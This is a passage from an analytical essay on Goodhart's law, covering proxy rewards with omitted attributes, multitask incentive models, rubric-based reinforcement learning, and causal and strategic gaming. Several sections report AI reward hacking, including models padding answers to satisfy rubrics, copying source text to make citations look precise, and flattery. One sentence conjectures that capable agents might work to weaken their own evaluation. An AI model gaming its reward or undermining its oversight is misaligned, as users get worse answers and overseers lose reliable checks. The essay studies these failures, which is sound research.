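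The same kind of error in the weights loses more utility when the frontier is straight. Cross and colleagues give an example with the goal 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b, where neither attribute can be negative. If the constraint is a + b ≤ 10, maximizing the proxy puts everything into b, and the goal reaches 10 instead of 20, a loss of half. If the constraint is a² + b² ≤ 100, the goal reaches 17.9 instead of 22.4, a loss of a fifth.

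A tradeoff proxy rarely leads to the worst state. Cross and colleagues show that it can do so only if the feasible set has a state that cannot be ranked against any other, because every other state is better in some attribute and worse in another. They call such sets "not terribly natural". In the recommender example, the worst state has zero of all four attributes, so every other state is at least as good in each one and no tradeoff proxy would lead there.

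The two results also differ in scope. Where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions hold, every proxy that leaves out the attribute in question does harm. Cross and colleagues prove only that at least one tradeoff proxy does harm, and other tradeoff proxies, including the goal itself, do not. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore lead to a good outcome, depending on its weights.

It is also hard to know when a list of attributes is complete. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxies make it serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction. A companion post, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, adds that an agent with only these two attributes might fund the robbery of a wealthier restaurant, which would be another case of an objective leaving something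 out.

### Changing the proxy as the world changes

In the recommender, a proxy that includes revenue and quality is a good guide at (2, 2, 6, 6) and a bad one beyond (5, 5, 5, 5). This suggests replacing the proxy during optimization, which Marklund and colleagues also favour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this remedy under the assumptions that guarantee harm from a fixed proxy. They also assume that the goal has diminishing or constant returns (it is concave) and that the feasible set has no dents (C is convex). Both functions must also be smooth.

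At regular intervals, a person inspects the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two inspections the robot might slightly increase an attribute included in the proxy and destroy a great deal of one left out. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

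Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that moves to a new state only if no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy score while changing some attributes less and none more. The person builds the proxy from the goal by keeping the attributes with the highest sensitivities and fixing all others at their present levels. If the sensitivities of the chosen attributes are strictly higher than the rest, every gain in the proxy near the present state is also a gain in the goal, because any resources the robot takes from an omitted attribute go to one where they raise the goal more.

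In the recommender example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). When revenue and quality are at 2 and diversity and well-being are at 6, the sensitivities are 0.25 for the first two and 0.083 for the others, so the proxy should include revenue and quality. The sensitivities become equal when all four attributes are at 5, and the person should then switch the robot off.

The guarantee can stop holding long before the system reaches the best state. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), worth 16, and the proxy can include only one attribute. Revenue and quality tie for the highest sensitivity. If the proxy is revenue, an efficient robot may take resources from quality and move to (1.41, 0, 7, 7), lowering the value to 15.4.

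The robot avoids this if it is instead restricted to leaving every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the goal, provided the proxy is the goal with those attributes held fixed. If the person also keeps changing the proxy to mention the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best feasible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, raising the goal to 18, and then trade well-being for quality in the same way, raising it to 20.

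Holding things constant also has problems. Another NeurIPS reviewer gives the example of a growing tree whose height the proxy does not include. The robot would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant. The method suits a world in which only the robot causes changes.

### What the remedy requires people to measure

To choose the right attributes, a person needs to know the sensitivity of each one in the present state. This depends on how much changing the attribute would affect the goal and how many resources the change would use. The same reviewer objected that anyone who knew the goal well enough to calculate this could use the goal itself as the reward and would not need a proxy. Neth similarly argues that because different attributes become important in different states, people must in principle be able to measure all of them, and that they use proxies because they can't.

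The objection is strong but incomplete. The method needs the goal only near the present state, and people may find it easier to judge what would help most now than to write down a function for every possible world. A gap in measurement also need not cause much utility loss. Suppose nobody can measure well-being, so the proxy omits it, but the robot leaves it at 6. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the other three attributes can then reach 4.62 each, for a total of 19.9 out of a possible 20. But this requires the robot to avoid affecting something nobody can measure, so nobody could check whether it had succeeded.

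The remedy also limits how far the robot can move between inspections. It must stay within the region where the current proxy is reliable, so a faster robot needs more frequent inspections. The robot must also not interfere with the inspections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that interaction is enough to avoid harm under these assumptions, but not that it is the only way.

Neth considers a less demanding approach, in which people only need to notice whether the goal is rising or falling. When it starts to fall, they switch off the optimizer, look for a better proxy and try again. This would stop the robot near 20 on the path in the recommender table. But the effects of optimization may appear late, and other events may also raise or lower the goal. A designer who saw well-being fall might not know whether the recommender or an economic crisis was responsible.

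### Rubrics that change during training

Language model developers face the problem of omission when they train on questions with no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice. They often score answers with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each question. Another language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward. Anything the rubric does not list is an unmentioned attribute.

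Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Some of the model's false gains came from verifiers that wrongly gave credit. With a weak verifier on medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the verifier newly credited early in training and 65% later. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

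Using a strong verifier did not solve the problem of omission. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without rubrics preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria about whether an answer contains something. Factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. This resembles the swap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, since a longer answer with more claims can meet more criteria while getting worse on qualities that the rubric omits.

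The experiment matches the theorem only approximately. The evidence linking these criteria to the decline is correlational, and the judges were language models. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark that also uses rubrics, the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training. The unlisted qualities also did not fall to their minimum, but the theorem assumes that training reaches the highest possible proxy score, which no real run does.

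Some developers now revise the rubric as the model changes. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for sources and write long reports. At each step, another language model compares several of its answers and proposes new criteria. Some reward strengths that the rubric does not yet cover, and others penalize bad behaviour that has just appeared, such as copying text word for word from sources to make citations look more precise. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 6.4 to 16.0 points higher on four benchmarks, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of revising the rubric.

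*RARE* (2026) tests the change more directly by continuing training from the same checkpoint in two branches for 20 steps, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. The revised rubric led to higher final scores for all three types of video. One reason to revise the rubric is that all eight sampled answers earned full marks on more and more of the original criteria, which could then no longer distinguish good answers from better ones.

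These methods don't require measuring sensitivity, and they choose criteria differently from the way the theorem supports. Shao and colleagues keep the new criteria on which the sampled answers differ most and drop those on which all answers score the same. A large difference in scores shows that the model could improve on a criterion, but not that the improvement matters much to people. A criterion that every answer meets may still be important, and later training can make the model worse on it once it is dropped. The initial criteria are never dropped, so this risk applies only to those added later. It can be avoided if the language model that writes the rubric detects the decline and proposes the criterion again.

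## Unmeasured quality as a problem of dividing effort

Economists studied unmeasured quality long before AI developers wrote rubrics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and to teach only the basic skills on the test.

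### Two kinds of teaching

In the model, a principal (such as a ministry) pays an agent (such as a teacher) who divides effort among several tasks. Each unit of effort costs the agent more than the last. The principal cannot observe effort, so pay consists of a fixed wage plus a reward for measured performance. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns.

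Suppose a teacher puts effort x into tested skills and y into untested ones, earns b per unit of x, and has the cost function

C = ½(x² + y²) + cxy − 6(x + y)

The last term means that teachers enjoy some work and would do it without a reward. The number c, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. The first-order conditions are

x + cy − 6 = b and y + cx − 6 = 0

and their solution is

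x = 6/(1 + c) + b/(1 − c²) and y = 6/(1 + c) − cb/(1 − c²)

If c is positive, the tasks are substitutes. Effort on one makes effort on the other harder, so a reward for tested skills reduces untested teaching. If c is negative, the tasks are complements, and the same reward increases both kinds of teaching. If c is zero, the reward does not change untested teaching. The table uses c = 0.5 and two possible goals. A unit of tested teaching is worth 6 under both goals, but the value of untested teaching differs between them.

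| Reward b | Tested effort | Untested effort | Goal if untested effort is worth 6 | Goal if untested effort is worth 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 48 | 96 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 84 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The teacher behaves the same way under both goals, but the reward helps one and harms the other. Total effort rises from 8 to 12, so tested effort increases by more than untested effort falls.

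Holmstrom and Milgrom choose the reward that maximizes the value of the work minus the agent's costs, including the cost of bearing risk. If the test has no noise, this reward equals the value of tested effort minus c times the value of untested effort. The reward is 3 for the first goal and −3 for the second. A negative reward would pay teachers for low scores, which they could easily produce, so the best practical choice for the second goal is no reward, even though the test is perfectly reliable.

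### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home-remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor cares only about total effort and will work up to some limit for a fixed wage. With that wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task over another and can divide the effort as the homeowner wishes. Any reward for punctuality, however small, draws all effort away from detail and makes the job worthless. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

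The result is so abrupt because the tasks are perfect substitutes. In the teaching example, a small reward moves only a little effort.

Besides weak incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, study a manager whose single task is to divide a fixed resource, which cannot be split between people in this way. They find that a firm should choose a manager who cares more than the firm does about the poorly measured dimension. The firm can then reward the well-measured dimension strongly, because the manager's own preferences limit how much the other is neglected.

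### Distorted measures

A measure can also distort effort by rewarding the right activity at the wrong times. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts based on something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best effort, even from a risk-neutral agent. The agent knows more than the principal about the circumstances and works hardest when effort raises the measure most, which may not be when effort is most valuable to the principal.

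Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version with two tasks. Effort a₁ and a₂ adds v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ to the goal and m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ to the measure, and costs ½(a₁² + a₂²). With a reward of b per unit of the measure, the agent chooses aᵢ = bmᵢ. The best reward is

b = (v₁m₁ + v₂m₂)/(m₁² + m₂²)

Budde calculates in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (2006) that a risk-neutral agent then produces cos²θ of the highest possible surplus, where θ is the angle between the vectors v and m. If only the first task is valuable but the measure counts both equally, θ is 45 degrees and the agent produces half of the highest possible surplus.

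A measure can be correlated with the true goal and still lead people to neglect unmeasured work that serves it. Gibbons, drawing on work by Baker, gives the example of a firm's earnings and its stock price, which may move together because the business cycle affects both. A manager whose pay depends on earnings may still neglect long-term investments that would raise the stock price.

Gibbons's version excludes competition between tasks. Budde extends the formula to tasks that interact and finds that the loss depends on the angle between the effort the agent chooses and the best effort. In one of Budde's examples with complementary tasks, the same measure loses a quarter of the surplus instead of half. If a measure weights every task as the goal does, it still loses nothing, however many tasks there are.

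### Wang and Huang's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, connected this field to AI by comparing misspecified rewards with employment contracts that leave things out. They noted that human agents have their own preferences, whereas a designer sets an AI agent's goal. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

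1. The quality of the agent's work has N ≥ 2 dimensions, such as accuracy and conciseness.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K < N.
3. The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Total effort cannot exceed a finite budget B.
5. An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of tool pairs that interact.

Effort eᵢ produces quality qᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the goal is the sum of wᵢqᵢ(eᵢ) with positive weights wᵢ. The agent maximizes a similar sum with different weights:

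- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers dimension i;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here rᵢ > 0 is the weight of dimension i in the evaluation. The mixing parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on the goal itself, which the agent has partly adopted.

The main proposition is that, under the first four axioms, every unevaluated dimension receives at most as much effort as it would in the best allocation, and the goal score is lower than the best possible.

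The proof is short if every dimension receives some effort. Dividing all the agent's weights by 1 − λ does not change its choice, but gives unevaluated dimensions their true weights and leaves evaluated ones with weights that are too high. The agent allocates its budget so that one more unit of effort has the same return in every dimension. Raising some weights raises this common return, and because returns diminish, an unevaluated dimension can match it only with less effort than it would receive under the true weights.

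The loss can be zero if some dimensions receive no effort. For example, an evaluated dimension may be so valuable that the best allocation puts the whole budget into it. An agent that overvalues this dimension will choose the same allocation.

### Short of the best, or worse than before?

Suppose two dimensions are equally important, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, and the evaluation covers only the first, with r₁ = 1. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 100.

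| λ | Evaluated effort | Unevaluated effort | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The last row lies outside Wang and Huang's assumptions and matches the earlier theorem, in which omitted attributes fall to their minimum. With λ = 0.5, the agent gives the unevaluated dimension less than half the effort it should get, but the goal is only 5% below its best value.

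Wang and Huang's model has no untrained agent, so it doesn't establish whether training made things worse, which depends on what the agent did before. Suppose the agent previously spent 36 on each dimension and left the rest of the budget unused, for a goal score of 12. Training then raises the goal score if λ is below about 0.77 and lowers it otherwise. In Neth's terms, the proposition establishes an ideal proxy loss but not an actual one.

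*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained on questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers. The reward rose 4.7-fold, and accuracy rose 1.1-fold even though it was not rewarded. Training on other rewards in the same study made models worse.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define the distortion index Dᵢ as the agent's weight on dimension i divided by its true weight wᵢ. The index equals 1 − λ for every unevaluated dimension and is higher for evaluated ones. They suggest calculating it before deployment to predict which dimensions will get too much or too little effort. For example, if human raters reward pleasing answers too much relative to accurate ones, the index for pleasing answers is high, which predicts flattery.

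According to their corollary, an evaluated dimension receives too much effort exactly when Dᵢ > 1, or equivalently when rᵢ > wᵢ. The example above contradicts this, because r₁ = w₁ and so D₁ = 1, but the first dimension receives 80 instead of 50. Even with r₁ = 0.1, it would receive about 55. The first-order conditions give a different threshold: Dᵢ must exceed the agent's common return on effort divided by the common return in the best allocation. In the example, this ratio is 0.79 when r₁ = 1. The index can still rank dimensions by how distorted they are, but finding the threshold requires solving for both allocations.

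Calculating the index also requires the true weights of all dimensions, including those nobody evaluates, and an estimate of λ. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, avoids this by using a different formula under the same name. That formula compares how well a set of test questions covers each dimension, so its results are not estimates of Wang and Huang's Dᵢ.

### Does it hold for any alignment method?

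Wang and Huang's proof needs more than their axioms, although they claim that the result holds for any alignment method and that no alignment researcher should deny the axioms. The third axiom requires only that effort respond to the evaluation. The proof also assumes that the agent exactly maximizes a weighted sum under a fixed budget, and that each dimension depends only on its own effort. Wang and Huang defend maximization as an "as if" assumption, meaning that the agent need not calculate a maximum as long as its behaviour fits one. That is an empirical claim about each trained agent, which they propose to test by varying budgets.

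The proof also assumes more than the second axiom states. It needs the evaluation to give some valuable dimensions no weight at all, which is often true but does not follow from the evaluation being finite. An evaluation can compress many dimensions into one number without distorting the goal. If the number is the goal score itself, K is 1, yet maximizing it produces the best allocation, as in Budde's undistorted case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly points out that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a task requires. Wang and Huang answer a related objection by saying that a single score lets the agent optimize in only one direction, but this is harmless if the goal rises fastest in that direction.

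The formula for the weights also assumes that the part of the agent's motivation that does not come from the evaluation has exactly the same weights as the goal. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's remedy violates this assumption. If the agent in the example with λ = 0.5 valued the unevaluated dimension at 2 instead of 1, its effective weights would be equal and it would choose the best allocation. A training method that produced this bias would avoid the loss without any further evaluation, but developers would need to know how large the bias should be.

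The theorem therefore covers only the methods that produce behaviour of the assumed form. It also concerns only one kind of reward hacking, the neglect of unmeasured quality. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from exploiting errors in a learned reward, gaming visible tests and manipulating the environment in which a program runs.

### Spillovers and larger budgets

Effort often improves several things at once. More careful reasoning, for example, may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Suppose that in the example with λ = 0.5, effort on evaluated quality also raises unevaluated quality, so that q₂ = √e₂ + √e₁. The agent now spends 90 on evaluated quality and 10 on unevaluated quality, while the best allocation is 80 and 20. The agent's choice leaves the goal only 1% below its best value. An untrained agent spends 36 on each. Compared with that agent, unevaluated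 quality rises from 12 to 12.6, although the effort devoted to it falls from 36 to 10.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that such spillovers weaken the distortion but argue that some under-investment remains as long as the correlation is imperfect. A weaker conclusion holds for any spillovers. If the agent exactly maximizes its mixture of evaluation and goal, its evaluation score is at least as high as in the best allocation, and its goal score is no higher. When the evaluation weights the covered dimensions correctly, the total value of the uncovered ones is therefore no higher than in the best allocation. With wrong weights, that total can be higher, because an overweighted dimension may greatly benefit an uncovered one.

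Spillovers can also come from learning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simple learner trained on the verdicts of an imperfect verifier. Two versions began with the same rate of accepted answers and the same share of false acceptances, but the rejected answers had different features. In one version, correctness soon fell as the verifier's reward rose. In the other, correctness and reward both kept rising over the range studied. The effect of optimization on correctness therefore depended on how learning from some answers affected others, which a list of evaluated dimensions does not describe.

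In Wang and Huang's model, a larger budget raises effort on every dimension if the weights stay fixed and every dimension receives effort. In the example without spillovers, quadrupling the budget to 400 gives the unevaluated dimension 80 units, more than the 50 it would receive under the best allocation of the original budget. The goal doubles from 13.4 to 26.8, which is still 5% below the best possible with the larger budget. If each kind of quality had a ceiling, this loss would eventually vanish as the budget grew. Training that makes an agent work longer can therefore improve unmeasured quality even while making the agent's division of effort worse. Wang and Huang conjecture that very capable agents would instead spend effort on weakening their own evaluation, which this model excludes.

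### More tools and less coverage

The fifth axiom supports a second proposition, about agents that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each pair of interacting tools adds at least one dimension of quality, such as whether the agent passes the right search result to the editor. The number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. If evaluation resources grow more slowly, the share of dimensions covered, K/N, approaches zero.

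This follows from the axiom. Wang and Huang also conclude that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed level of coverage, but the proposition they cite, their first, does not prove that distortion grows as coverage falls. Suppose every pair of tools interacts, evaluators can check ten dimensions per tool, all dimensions matter equally, λ = 0.5, and quality is again the square root of effort. The last two columns show how far the goal falls below its best value under two assumptions about the reward.

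| Tools | Dimensions | Covered | Loss if each covered dimension has reward weight 1 | Loss if covered dimensions share a total reward weight of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 2% | 1% | 73% |

In the first case, the loss eventually shrinks because the agent puts less than 8% of its total effort into the few covered dimensions and divides the rest according to the goal. In the second, the reward for each covered dimension grows as coverage falls, and the agent neglects almost everything else. The proposition does not determine which case is more realistic. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation omits, which could help answer that question.

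The covered share, K/N, also depends on how an analyst counts dimensions. Wang and Huang accept that N is partly subjective and reply that their results require only K < N. That condition is enough for the first proposition, but splitting one uncovered dimension into ten lowers K/N without changing the agent or its work. If a few dimensions account for most of the value, an evaluation that weights them well can keep the loss small even when it covers a tiny fraction of the N dimensions.

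## Causal Goodhart and optimizers that intervene

The theorems about noise and tails mostly describe choosing among options whose scores are fixed, as when a ministry picks the highest-scoring of 100 schools. An optimizer that acts on the world can also change the scores. For example, a teacher who moves effort from untested to tested skills changes what pupils learn as well as how they score. A correlation between proxy and goal may then be a poor guide to the result.

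### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimizers into two clusters. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on how good each one is, and is judged only by its final output. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution, such as a set of weights for a neural network, and scores the result. A controller acts on one world as events unfold. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it flies only one path, and each adjustment affects which paths it can still take.

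This difference affects how to measure optimization strength. For simulated annealing, the options and their scores are given, so an analyst can compare the output with a random option. For a missile, the analyst has to compare the path it took with paths it did not take. This requires deciding which of those paths count as possible and what an unguided missile would have done, so the base distribution is partly a matter of judgement.

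Demski describes systems that resemble agents to different degrees. A bottle cap keeps water in but senses nothing. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant works like a very complex thermostat, with no explicit target inside it. A guided missile may keep a simple model of where its target is, but it probably calculates its course with a formula. A chess program is a controller during a game, since every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching possible continuations.

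A planner like the chess program shows how the clusters overlap, because it selects inside its model of the world and then acts once in the real one. Engineers also use selection to produce controllers, for example when they train a robot's software in a simulator. A gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts is also hard to classify. The machines never change, as in selection, but every pull costs real money, so Demski counts this as control. Evolution tests many variants, as selection does, but never produces a final output. Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system rather than two kinds of system.

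### Three graphs that fit the same data

Suppose pupils learn eight months' worth of material a year at half of all schools and six months' worth at the other half. Half of all schools have a good library. Of these, 82% are eight-month schools, compared with 18% of the schools without a good library. At least three causal graphs could produce these figures, where an arrow means that a change in one variable would change the other:

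- Goal → proxy: pupils who read well ask for books, and the school buys them.
- Goal ← common cause → proxy: a good head teacher improves the lessons and also buys books.
- Proxy → goal: the books make pupils learn more.

A ministry can observe which schools have a good library, or it can give every school one. Statisticians write E[G | M = 1] for the average of the goal G where the proxy M already equals 1, and E[G | do(M = 1)] for the average after someone sets M to 1. Setting a variable removes the arrows into it in the causal graph, because its usual causes no longer affect it.

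| Graph | Learning at schools that already have a good library | Learning if the ministry gives every school one |
|---|---|---|
| Goal → proxy | 7.64 | 7.00 |
| Goal ← common cause → proxy | 7.64 | 7.00 |
| Proxy → goal | 7.64 | 7.64 |

Under all three graphs, good libraries help the ministry choose schools. But buying books leaves learning at the original average of 7.00 unless the books themselves improve it.

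In the common-cause example, half of all schools have a good head teacher. These schools have a 90% chance of being eight-month schools and, independently, a 90% chance of having a good library. For the other schools, both chances are 10%. Average learning is therefore 7.8 months with a good head teacher and 6.2 without. Of the schools with good libraries, 90% have a good head teacher, so they average 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6.2 = 7.64 months. Buying books for every school does not change the head teachers, so the average remains 0.5 × 7.8 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 7.00 months.

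More data on libraries and learning would not distinguish the graphs, since all three produce the same joint distribution. A theorem that uses only this distribution gives the same result for all of them, and that result describes the effect of selection. Selecting schools with good libraries makes every kind of school that has one twice as common. Buying books for all schools makes schools with both a good library and a good head teacher only 1.1 times as common, but makes schools with a good library and no good head teacher ten times as common. No rule that reweights schools by their proxy score alone can change these two groups by different factors.

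### Where the intervention happens

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three cases by which variable someone changes. Buying the books is metric manipulation, because it sets the proxy directly. In an intermediary intervention, someone changes a variable on the path from goal to proxy. For example, pupils' knowledge determines their answers, which determine their scores. A school that alters the answer sheets therefore raises the scores without affecting the knowledge.

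In a shared cause intervention, someone changes the common cause. If the ministry trained every head teacher to be a good one, average learning would rise to 7.8 months and 90% of schools would have good libraries. But libraries would no longer predict learning, because differences between head teachers were the only link between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect because the correlation has disappeared, even though learning has improved.

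Causal Goodhart can occur even when the model is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds many in one area, they may slow the wind enough to make the original figures wrong. A mistaken causal model can also cause problems without any intervention. If the ministry considers only schools with good head teachers, those with good libraries are no better than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to extremal Goodhart, because the relationship is different among the schools it considers.

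*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) tested whether learning algorithms confuse observing a variable with setting it. In its simulation, a dog wants to walk in the sun and has a barometer. Sun follows a natural high reading 82% of the time, but the dog can also press a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the weather. Walking without a coat earns a reward of 8 in the sun and −8 in the rain, and waiting or pressing the button earns −1. The walk earns 5.12 on average after a natural high reading, but 0 after a press, because sun and rain are then equally likely. A dog that waits for a natural high reading averages 4.12 overall, and one that presses the button whenever the reading is low averages 2.06.

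The dog learned to wait in all ten training runs with the A2C algorithm and to press the button in all ten with DQN. DQN learns from a store of past experience, and Ashton suspects that this mixes high readings that occurred naturally with those the dog produced. The reward function was correct in both cases, so the failure was in what the learner inferred. A theorem about goals and proxies that leaves out the learning algorithm could not have predicted this difference.

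### Is Goodhart's law only about selection?

Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, only the causal one requires the optimizer to intervene. Manheim's *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* places optimizers on a continuum between selection and control. Manheim considers gradient descent selection in almost all applications, even though it moves through the possibilities step by step, as a controller would. In this account, causal Goodhart needs little optimization pressure. Suppose someone wants as much water in a cup as possible. Filling it until it overflows is an extremal failure. Breaking the cup against a wall while moving it closer to catch more water is a causal failure, even if the cup was nowhere near full. In the library example, buying books for one school fails for the same reason as buying them for thousands, so limiting optimization strength would reduce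 the expense without making the books effective.

Goodhart's law arguably applies only to selection. It requires a proxy that the system optimizes and a separate goal. A selection process has an explicit score that an analyst can compare with the goal. A controller, such as a thermostat or a plant, may have no explicit objective. An observer then has to infer one from its behaviour, and it is unclear what else inside it could serve as the proxy. A controller that does contain an explicit objective probably uses it to search for plans, and the law can apply to that search.

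However, selection and intervention are not alternatives when the options are themselves actions. Suppose the common-cause graph is correct and the ministry has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Schools with a good library (proxy) | Average learning (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 7.0 |
| Train head teachers | 90% | 7.8 |
| Buy books for every school | 100% | 7.0 |

If the ministry picks the policy with the highest proxy score, it buys books. This choice is selection in Demski's sense if the ministry compares the policies in an accurate simulation, but it is also a decision to intervene. Switching from training head teachers to buying books raises the proxy and lowers the goal, so the proxy and the goal are a hackable pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

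The hackability theorems score each policy by what happens when an agent follows it, so they already cover intervention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes does too, because it involves a robot that changes the world. The tail theorems can also cover intervention if their base distribution consists of policies and each score describes the result of carrying one out. They do not justify assuming that a correlation measured across schools also holds across policies. Checking the correlation across policies requires experiments or a reliable causal model.

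### When another agent responds

In adversarial Goodhart, the other agent doesn't have to change the world either. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case where the agent filters the options before a regulator selects among them. The regulator's proxy is its goal plus an error X, and the agent filters by the agent's own goal multiplied by X.

Suppose a textbook publisher nominates schools for a ministry's prize and wants the winners to use its books. X is 1 if the test suits a school's pupils and −1 if it does not. The publisher nominates the schools with X = 1 that use its books and the schools with X = −1 that use other books. If X is unrelated to the choice of books and both are evenly split, half of the nominated schools use the publisher's books, so the list looks fair. But if every school teaches either six or eight months' worth of material, only eight-month schools with X = 1 can score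 9. All the nominees with that score use the publisher's books, compared with half of the schools that score 9 nationally.

Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for cases in which the regulator also rewards the agent for a high proxy score. In the original story, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, which changed the relationship between the number of dead cobras and the number of living ones. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises its score by selection instead. For example, a school that receives money for high average scores might admit only pupils who already score well, which raises the average without anyone learning more.

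### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists study such responses as strategic classification. An institution scores people by their features, and people who know the scoring rule change their features to get a better score. The standard model, as *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) explains, assumes that these changes do not affect the true outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) instead uses causal graphs to separate gaming from improvement.

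They give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. This rule makes applicants more skilled if contributing builds skill, but if skill instead leads people to contribute, it produces more contributions and no more skill.

In the model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximizes

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score and c the cost of the change. Improvement is the average true quality after everyone has responded, minus the average before. Miller and colleagues say that a rule incentivizes improvement if this number is positive and gaming otherwise. "Gaming" therefore includes both rules that leave quality unchanged and rules that make it worse.

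A rule can produce improvement even if it rewards something that has no effect on quality. Suppose reading time raises ability, ability raises the test score, and a rule rewards only the score. A pupil can change reading time by a and can also set the score b points higher by other means, such as test tricks. The cost is

½√(1 + c²) × (a² + b²) + cab

The pupil's best choice is a = −c and b = √(1 + c²). If c is 0, the pupil uses only test tricks and ability does not change. If c is −0.75, reading makes the tricks easier, so reading time and ability both rise by 0.75. If c is 0.75, both fall by 0.75. The negative and positive cases correspond to complements and substitutes in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which Miller and colleagues cite. Whether a rule causes gaming therefore depends on how hard the actions are for people as well as on the causal graph.

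Their main theorem concerns a method that can solve every problem of this kind. Given the data and people's costs, it finds a rule that causes improvement or correctly reports that none exists. They prove that anyone with such a method could use it to discover the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, provided they already know which variables have an arrow between them. The proof takes one pair of variables at a time:

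1. Treat variable B as the quality to improve, and make every change too expensive except changes to variable A.
2. If the arrow runs from A to B, some change to A raises B, and the method must find a rule that rewards it.
3. If the arrow runs from B to A, no change to A can affect B, and the method must report failure.

The theorem assumes that whenever an arrow runs from one variable to another, some change to the first can raise the average of the second. This holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

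Observational data alone generally cannot show which way causation runs, so no reliable method for designing incentives can depend only on such data, however the institution learns its rule. Miller and colleagues point out that the problem is not unsolvable, since experiments can reveal causes. A ministry that rewards good libraries might also improve learning by luck, without knowing why.

### Predictions that change what they predict

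People can respond to a prediction without trying to influence it. If a navigation app predicts that a side road will be fastest, so many drivers may take it that it becomes jammed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses this example to argue that performative prediction is more than another name for Goodhart's law, because no driver is manipulating a measure.

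Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the response with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, it is the effect of setting the model to θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss (its prediction error) on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

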